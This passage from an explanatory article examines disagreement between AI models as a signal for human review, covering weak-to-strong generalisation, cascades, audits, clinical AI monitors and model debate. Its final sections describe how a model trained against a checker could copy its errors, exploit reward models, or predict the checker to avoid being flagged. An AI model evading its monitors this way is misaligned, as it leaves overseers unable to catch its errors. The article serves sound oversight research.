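These numbers are optimistic, since the agent developed the prompts on the same 140 proofs. One prompt also rejected up to 37.3% of correct proofs, so flagging every proof that any prompt rejects would flag at least that share of correct proofs. If 50 of 1,000 proofs were flawed, this rule would raise at least 354 false alarms, and at most about 12% of the flagged proofs would be flawed.

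To fix this, the researchers ran a second search, for a set of prompts whose verdicts are combined by vote. The resulting method calls the model 12 times, five of them with the same general grading prompt, and accepts a proof if at least eight of the verdicts are in favour. Voting improved balanced accuracy by up to 9.1 points and brought Qwen3.5-35B roughly level with the commercial models. The gains carried over to models and datasets that weren't used in the search.

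For a checker that judges answers, w in the formulas is its error rate at judging, which can be much lower than its error rate at doing the task. It is unclear whether this applies outside mathematics, because a weak checker can inspect each step of a proof but has nothing to inspect in a short factual answer.

### Disagreement as a correction

Disagreement between a strong model and a weak one can also be interpreted in the opposite way, as the strong model correcting the weak one's mistakes. If so, the strong model is most useful where the two differ.

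This interpretation comes from research on weak-to-strong generalisation, in which a strong model learns from a weaker model's labels and ends up more accurate than its teacher. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, introduced it at OpenAI as a stand-in for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. They trained a small model on correct answers, had it label new examples, and trained a large model on those labels. For comparison, they trained another copy of the large model on correct answers. Their measure of success was

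performance gap recovered = (student − weak teacher) / (strong model trained on correct answers − weak teacher)

A student that only matches its teacher scores 0, and one that does as well as if it had learned from correct answers scores 1. When a roughly GPT-2-level model taught GPT-4 on language tasks, the student typically recovered about half of the gap between those two levels. It recovered nearly 80% when the training objective also rewarded confident predictions, even if they contradicted the teacher. Results were much poorer for predicting which chatbot answers people prefer.

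In this experiment, larger student models agreed with their teacher's mistakes less often than smaller ones did, so disagreement on those mistakes rose as the capability gap widened.

But all the students copied some of the errors. Without the extra term, students often agreed with the teacher on more questions than it got right. Suppose a teacher is right on 70% of yes-or-no questions and the student agrees with it on 80%. They can both be right on at most 70%, so they must both be wrong on at least 10%, which is a third of the teacher's errors. A model's former teacher is a poor choice of checker because training has given the two shared errors. Burns and colleagues warn that future models may imitate human errors better than these students imitated a small model's, which would make this problem worse.

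### What the theorem guarantees

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved a result that seems to support the idea of disagreement as correction. It concerns models that predict numbers, with error measured as the average squared difference from the truth. The same measure applied to the student and its weak teacher is called the misfit. The theorem says that

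student's error ≤ teacher's error − misfit

If the teacher's error is 0.10 and the misfit (the student's remaining disagreement with the teacher after training) is 0.04, the student's error is at most 0.06. The student must have improved on the teacher by at least the size of the misfit, so a larger misfit implies a larger minimum improvement.

The theorem has three conditions. First, the functions the student can learn must form a convex set, meaning that a weighted average of any two is also in the set. The set is convex if training changes only the network's last linear layer. Second, the set must contain the true function. Third, training must find the function in the set that is closest to the teacher's labels over the whole distribution of inputs.

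The proof is geometric. The student is the closest point in the set to the teacher, and the truth is another point in the set. Because the set is convex, the line from the student to the teacher and the line from the student to the truth form an angle of at least 90 degrees. Pythagoras's theorem then gives the inequality. A second theorem relaxes the last two conditions but adds error terms, which shrink as the set comes closer to containing the truth and as the training sample grows.

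The result doesn't show which of the student's answers are right. Suppose there are two inputs and the true value is 1 for both. The teacher labels the first 1 and the second 0, and the student can only learn to give the same value for both. It fits the teacher's labels best by giving 0.5 for each. The teacher's average squared error is 0.5 and the student's is 0.25, and the difference equals the misfit of 0.25, as the theorem requires. The student disagrees with the teacher by the same amount on both inputs, but its answer is worse than the teacher's on the first and better on the second.

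The theorem also applies only to a student that learned from this particular teacher. A primary model that was never trained on the checker's labels can disagree with the checker for any reason, including that the primary model is wrong.

Mulgund and Pabbaraju (2025), in *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss*, extended the result to classification. Their version still needs the convex set and the true function, and it reverses the usual training objective. Real sets of classifiers often aren't convex, so they average many versions of the last layer, with an error term that disappears as the number of versions grows. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) adds that the weak teacher must itself be accurate and well calibrated, and that the student must not train on its labels for too long. Burns and colleagues had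 already seen the effect of training too long when the student was much more capable than the teacher. The student's accuracy rose at first, then fell as it learned the teacher's errors.

### Both interpretations can be right

Goel and colleagues provide data on how much knowledge a weak model has that a strong one lacks. They repeated the weak-to-strong experiment with 12 pairs of models on 15 language tasks, using teachers of 1 to 3 billion parameters and students of 7 to 9 billion. The more similar the two models were beforehand, the less the student tended to gain from training (a correlation of −0.85). Differences in accuracy accounted for most of this correlation, but after adjusting for them it was still statistically significant, at −0.35.

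They also trained the strong models on correct answers and compared them with the weak teachers. On questions where only the strong model trained this way was right, students trained on the weak labels were right 71.9% of the time, so they had corrected many of their teacher's mistakes. On questions where only the weak teacher was right, the students were still right 42.2% of the time. They must have learned those answers from the teacher, so in some of the disagreements the weak model had knowledge that the strong model lacked.

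Their averages allow a rough test of a weaker checker. The strong models trained on correct answers were right on 86.3% of items and the weak teachers on 79.2%. If the higher ceiling that Goel and colleagues report is the share of items that at least one of the two got right, that share was 89.2%. Treating the strong model as the primary and assuming yes-or-no questions, as in Burns and colleagues' language tasks, gives these results:

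| Outcome | Share of items |
|---|---|
| Both right | 76.3% |
| Only the strong primary wrong | 2.9% |
| Only the weak checker wrong | 10.0% |
| Both wrong | 10.8% |

The models disagree on 12.9% of items. The strong model is right in 78% of those disagreements, so its answer is the better choice when no further checking is possible. But it is wrong in the other 22%, compared with 13.7% of items overall. A reviewer would find about 1.6 times as many of its errors by reading the disagreements as by reading the same number of items at random.

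Disagreement can be a reason both to trust the stronger model over the weaker one and to have a person check the stronger model's answer.

Low recall is the bigger problem. Disagreement with the weak checker exposes only 21% of the strong model's errors, because both models make the rest. The correlation between their errors is about 0.57, not far below 0.68, the point at which flagging disagreements would be no better than random review. These are averages over 15 tasks, and the result on any one task could be quite different.

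### When the larger model is the weaker one

All of this depends on knowing which model is more accurate on the task, and size doesn't always show that. Larger models sometimes do worse, which is called inverse scaling. Burns and colleagues use the term for a beneficial case, in which larger student models were worse at imitating their teacher's errors. When inverse scaling affects the task itself, the smaller model is more often right when the two disagree, so it is a mistake to assume that the larger model is correcting the smaller one.

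In Gorbett and Jana's results, Llama-3-8B answered 67% of TriviaQA questions correctly without a passage, and the much smaller Llama-1B answered 42% correctly. When the prompt included a passage of relevant text, the larger model's accuracy fell to 43% and the smaller one's rose to 55%. The smaller model was therefore right more often on questions that only one of them got right. Answers were limited to eight tokens, and the larger model may have used them up on a longer opening phrase, so the drop probably doesn't reflect a loss of knowledge. But anyone who used it as a stronger checker in that setup would have been relying on the less accurate model.

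Charikar and colleagues found something similar when training data was scarce. A simpler model learned a more useful representation of the data than a more complex one, so in their terms the simpler model was the strong one.

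## Deciding what people review

In the simplest review queue, software ranks each day's outputs from most to least disagreement, and people work down the list until they run out of time. A service that has to answer immediately can't wait for the full list, so its operators set a threshold in advance. If people can check 10% of outputs, the threshold is the disagreement score that 10% of recent outputs exceeded. The operators have to reset it regularly, because a change in the inputs can raise disagreement and send people more outputs than they can check.

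If the budget is flexible, a team can set the threshold based on costs instead. When a review costs £5 and an error that gets through costs £100, it is worth reviewing any output with more than a 5% chance of being wrong. The team can roughly estimate that chance at each score from past reviews.

A yes-or-no comparison of two answers has no threshold to adjust, but using more models provides one. Courvoisier, Buitrago-Garcia and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond human gold standards*, had eight small open models read 1,020 abstracts of clinical trials and decide whether each trial tested a drug. They then tried different combinations of the models. The system accepted an answer if enough models gave it, and left the other abstracts to people. These are the median results, with the last column calculated from the other two:

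| Agreement required | Abstracts left to people | Accuracy of accepted answers | Accepted errors, as a share of all abstracts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 3 models | 0.2% | 92.9% | 7.1% |
| 3 of 4 | 8.2% | 96.2% | 3.5% |
| 4 of 5 | 13.4% | 97.8% | 1.9% |
| 3 of 3 | 23.9% | 98.2% | 1.4% |

Four of five looks like a good compromise. It lets through slightly more errors than three of three but leaves people with little more than half as many abstracts to review. For comparison, two human reviewers, with a third to settle their differences, were right on 96.3% of abstracts.

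These accuracies may be too high. The researchers rechecked the human labels only where at least four models agreed on a different answer, and they changed 38 of those 88 labels. Any mistake that the models shared with the people went unchecked and counts as a right answer.

### Auditing the agreed answers

Every review queue based on disagreement has this problem. Suppose a system produces 10,000 outputs, and people review the 1,000 with the most disagreement and find 300 errors. That result is consistent with very different numbers of errors among the rest:

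| | Few shared errors | Many shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Errors found in the 1,000 flagged outputs | 300 | 300 |
| Errors in the 9,000 other outputs | 45 | 900 |
| Recall | 87% | 25% |
| Errors expected in a random audit of 200 of the 9,000 | 1 | 20 |

Reviewers who see only the flagged outputs can't tell these situations apart, because precision is 30% in both. An audit of 200 randomly chosen unflagged outputs would easily distinguish them.

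The audit also provides an estimate of recall. If it finds 8 errors in 200, about 4% of the unflagged outputs are wrong, or 360 in total, and recall is about 45%. With a sample this small, the true recall could plausibly be between 30% and 66%. Even if the audit finds no errors, the error rate could still be as high as about 1.5%, which would be 135 errors. It is best to mix the audited outputs into the ordinary queue unmarked, so that reviewers don't read them less carefully.

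*Evaluating Language Models for Biomedical Fact-Checking* (Reisle, Grisdale and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar audit of CIViC, a public database of cancer mutations that people compile from research papers. A language model checked their work by comparing each entry with its source paper three times, and the software flagged the entry if any of the three verdicts contradicted it.

The researchers then reviewed 90 random entries. They found errors in 4 of the 14 flagged entries and 3 of the 76 unflagged ones, so reviewing only the flagged entries, 15.6% of the sample, would have caught about 57% of the errors. They could calculate this only because they had also read unflagged entries. But the estimate is based on just seven errors, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 18% to 90%.

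### Escalating to a stronger model

A flagged case can go to a stronger model instead of a person. This setup is called a cascade, and people usually use it to save money by running the expensive model only when cheaper ones disagree.

*Agreement-Based Cascading for Efficient Inference* (Kolawole, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) describes a version that needs no training. Several small models answer first. If a large enough share of them agree, the system uses their answer, and otherwise it passes the question to the next level of larger models. Suppose three small models each cost 5% as much to run as a large one, and they disagree on 30% of questions. The total cost is then 15% + 30% = 45% of the cost of always using the large model. The cascade loses no accuracy as long as the small models' agreed answers are wrong no more often than the large model's would be on those questions.

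Agreement is harder to define for open-ended text. Soiffer, Kolawole and Smith (2025), in *Semantic Agreement Enables Efficient Open-Ended LLM Cascades*, measured how similar the small models' answers were in meaning. If one answer was similar enough to the others, the system used it; otherwise, the system called Llama-3.1-70B. With 40% of the large model's computation, the system correctly answered 84.3% of questions about a supplied passage, compared with 82.7% for the large model alone. It equalled the large model on translation from French and came close on news summaries.

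The agreement-based cascade did worse on TriviaQA, where the models had to answer from memory. It scored 75.0%, compared with 80.7% for the large model and 77.6% for a cascade based on a single small model's own confidence. A likely reason is that small models lack many of the same facts and sometimes agree on a plausible wrong answer.

Flagged answers can go to a stronger model or a person, and the choice affects how many errors remain. Suppose 100 of 1,000 answers are wrong, and the system flags 150 answers, including 60 of the wrong ones. A stronger model that is right on 80% of the flagged answers leaves 30 errors among them, and a person who is right on 90% leaves 15. The 40 unflagged errors remain either way, so the total is 70 with the model or 55 with the person. The stronger model is faster and usually cheaper, but it may share errors with the models it is checking. It also can't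 be used to check a developer's most capable model, because the developer has nothing stronger.

### Measuring how well routing works

Routing means choosing which model handles each question. A common measure of routing is the performance gap recovered, which here is the share of the accuracy gap between the weaker and stronger models that routing closes. Burns and colleagues also used the performance gap recovered for weak-to-strong training.

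For example, suppose the weaker model is right 56% of the time and the stronger one 72%. If sending a fifth of the questions to the stronger model raises accuracy to 66%, routing has recovered 10 of the 16 points between the models, or 0.63 of the gap. Sending a random fifth would recover 0.2 on average. To avoid depending on one threshold, researchers average this fraction over every share of questions sent, from none to all.

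Gorbett and Jana also used cross-model perplexity to decide which questions the checker should answer instead of the primary model. On MMLU, this recovered an average of 0.803 of the gap between the two models, compared with 0.546 when they used the primary model's entropy. The paper describes 0 as the score for random routing, but its formula gives 0.5, because sending a random share of questions to the checker recovers the same share of the gap. So routing by entropy was barely better than random, and routing by perplexity was much better.

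The MMLU result has little practical value as a way to save money, though. To calculate perplexity, the stronger model has to process every question, and on MMLU it could give its own answer for almost the same cost. Routing would save more on GSM8K, where answers are long, but there perplexity scored only 0.628 and entropy 0.583. (Even perfect routing may fall well short of 1. If half the questions need the stronger model and the weaker one is never right where the stronger one is wrong, the best possible average is 0.75.)

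### Other uses for the checker's computing budget

The money spent on a checker could buy a stronger primary model instead. When software compares two models' answers to each question, it flags the same questions whichever model is the primary. Both models give the same answer to every unflagged question, so if people settle every flag correctly, the same errors remain either way.

The previous section's example included models with 50 and 20 errors in 1,000 answers and an error correlation of 0.25. They disagree on about 53 answers, and reviewing those leaves about 9 errors. Using only the better model and reviewing 53 random answers would leave 19. The weaker model is therefore worth having, unless the money it costs could buy a single model that makes fewer than 9 errors, which would also save the reviewers' time.

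Repeated sampling from the primary model is usually a worse use of money than running a separate checker. On three of Gorbett and Jana's four tests, ten samples gave a weaker signal than one answer from a more accurate checker, and sampling can't expose an error that the model makes every time.

Some tasks allow a direct test, which is better than a second opinion. *Beyond Leaderboards* (Grynets, Koziuberda and colleagues, 2026) used language models to convert database code from one system to another and to judge the results. The judging cost more than twice as much as the conversion, and one judge changed its verdict on 16.2% of items when asked again, even at a setting meant to minimise randomness. Checking 216 converted pieces of code against a real database confirmed that 108 were correct.

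### Monitoring a brain-scan tool

Radiology provides a detailed test of disagreement on a commercial product. Fang, Johnston and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI*, built a monitor for a tool, cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration, that looks for bleeding in brain scans. The tool reports whether it found bleeding, but its inner workings are secret. The monitor consists of five neural networks trained on 18,370 other scans, and it counts how many of them agree with the tool. The researchers tested it on 2,919 past scans:

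| | Tool right | Tool wrong |
|---|---|---|
| All five networks agree with the tool | 1,479 | 138 |
| At least one disagrees | 848 | 454 |

Flagging every scan with at least one dissenting network would send 45% of the scans to review. The tool would be wrong on 35% of the flagged scans, compared with 20% of scans chosen at random, and reviewers would see 77% of its errors. All five networks make the same mistake as the tool on the remaining 138.

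Most of those shared errors were missed bleeds, which are dangerous. The paper's counts imply that the tool missed 532 of the 1,315 scans with bleeding, and that all five networks also missed 117 of those 532. Fang and colleagues say the shared errors mostly involved very subtle bleeding or features that look like bleeding.

A radiologist probably wouldn't accept a queue containing 45% of all scans, so the researchers chose stricter thresholds. They flagged a finding of bleeding if no more than two networks agreed with it, and a finding of no bleeding only if none did. They also adjusted the mix of scans, because 45% of their test scans showed bleeding, compared with about 17% at their hospital. Judging from the accuracy gains and false-alarm rates they report, roughly 70% of the flagged "no bleeding" findings were wrong when 30% of scans showed bleeding, about 50% when 15% did, and about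 20% when 5% did. A threshold that works in an emergency department could therefore waste a lot of time in an outpatient clinic.

The monitor also prompts radiologists to trust the tool more when all five networks agree with it. Stanford HAI's *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI* (2026), a policy brief by members of the same team, says doctors are more likely to use an AI result when the system states its confidence. In the 117 cases above, the prompt would have encouraged radiologists to accept a missed bleed. The researchers acknowledge this risk. They calculated their accuracy gains by assuming that radiologists always settle flagged scans correctly, which the study did not test.

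### The cost of false flags

Reviewing every disagreement can take a lot of work. *AI in Lung Nodules on Chest CT* compared an AI tool's findings with radiologists' original reports on 650 scans. They differed in some way on 546 scans, or 84%. A specialist who reviewed the differences sided with the original report in all but two. If the tool had been used to check the radiologists, each correction would have required about 270 reviews.

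*Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* notes that the number of cases needing a further opinion depends heavily on how often the AI and the doctors disagree, and that retrospective simulations may underestimate this extra work.

Differences in wording cause false flags too. In *From API to Action*, four language models extracted details from 67 reports of clinical trials. They agreed less than half the time on which part of the body each treatment targeted, but experts judged their answers highly accurate. Most of the differences came from interchangeable terms or from trials that had no target to report. Software that recognises equivalent terms would remove many of these flags before people had to review them.

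Flagging correct answers wastes reviewers' time and may also teach them to expect flagged answers to be right. A reviewer who has just approved 20 in a row may read the next one less carefully.

### Can reviewers settle the dispute?

Flagging an error helps only if the reviewer recognises it. *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 106 people, who each answered 48 difficult two-choice questions about law, surgery and translation from Lojban, an invented language. Participants gave their own view, then saw an answer from a 2023 version of GPT-4, which they knew was usually but not always right. They then spent about 20 minutes researching each question online.

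After researching the questions, participants were right on 74% of them, or 73% if the model had also suggested what to research. The model alone was right on 75%. Research made people more confident in the model's answer even when it was wrong, although the increase was smaller than when it was right. Many took a failure to find contradicting evidence as confirmation.

The participants were not experts, and they saw the model's argument for only one answer. In a smaller experiment with an older model, Recchia and colleagues showed some people arguments for both answers. Those participants were right 73% of the time, compared with 69% for the others and 75% for the model alone. Seeing both arguments may help, but it did not make people more accurate than the model they were checking.

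A weak checker makes the flags less precise, so reviewers need to be more accurate. Suppose reviewers who are right 74% of the time replace 1,000 flagged answers with their own, leaving 260 errors. This reduces the errors if 300 of the flagged answers were wrong, but adds 60 if only 200 were.

Experts do better in their own fields, but they don't always agree. In *Enhancing the quality and trustworthiness of large language model-generated summaries*, experts judged whether statements in summaries of cancer research matched the original text. Their agreement was only 0.36 to 0.43, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. So some flagged cases may have no answer that a second reviewer would confirm.

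### Letting the models discuss it first

The two models can also work through their disagreement before anyone reviews it. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, using 620 expert-level questions on which two strong models disagreed and one of them was right. A weaker model stood in for the human judge. In a debate, each strong model had to defend its original answer. In the collaborative version, the models looked for the exact point on which they differed, and either could change its answer.

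The judge was right 62.1% of the time after collaboration, 57.0% after reading separate arguments from each model, and 49.2% after debate, which is no better than choosing between the two answers at random. Always choosing the more accurate model's answer would have been right 64.6% of the time, so collaboration is mainly useful to someone who doesn't know which model is better.

The judge also contributed very little. The models reached agreement in at least 96% of cases, and the judge accepted their shared answer in all but two of 607. Since the final answer was wrong 38% of the time, roughly a third of the discussions must have ended with both models agreeing on a wrong answer. Anyone using this method for review should flag the case before the discussion starts, because the models usually end up agreeing even when their answer is wrong.

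### Training against the signal

Developers might also train the primary model to disagree less with its checker. Disagreement would then fall either because the primary model makes fewer mistakes or because it learns to make the same mistakes as the checker, and developers couldn't tell which from the number of flags.

Suppose the primary model gets 100 of 1,000 answers wrong, the checker gets 80 wrong, and they share 30 errors. Reviewing every disagreement would leave only those 30 uncorrected. If training makes the primary model copy the checker exactly, its own errors fall from 100 to 80, but the models no longer disagree, so all 80 errors go unreviewed. This kind of copying happened to some extent in OpenAI's weak-to-strong experiments.

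Disagreement can also serve as a penalty in preference training. There, a reward model predicts how highly people would rate an answer, and the language model learns to write answers that score well. Some answers may score well by exploiting a flaw in the reward model. One defence is to use several reward models and subtract the spread of their scores (the standard deviation, in this made-up example) from the average:

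| Answer | Scores from three reward models | Average | Average minus spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good answer | 6, 6, 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Bad answer that fools one model | 5, 5, 14 | 8 | 3.8 |
| Bad answer that fools all three | 9, 9, 9 | 9 | 9 |

Without the penalty, both bad answers score higher than the good one. The penalty eliminates the bad answer that only one reward model overrates, but it has no effect on the one that all three overrate, so training would still favour that answer.

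A model that can predict its checker's output could match that output and avoid being flagged. Developers who train against one checker therefore need another that played no part in the training. They also need to keep auditing random samples of the answers on which the model and checker agree, since an audit can find errors that every checker misses.
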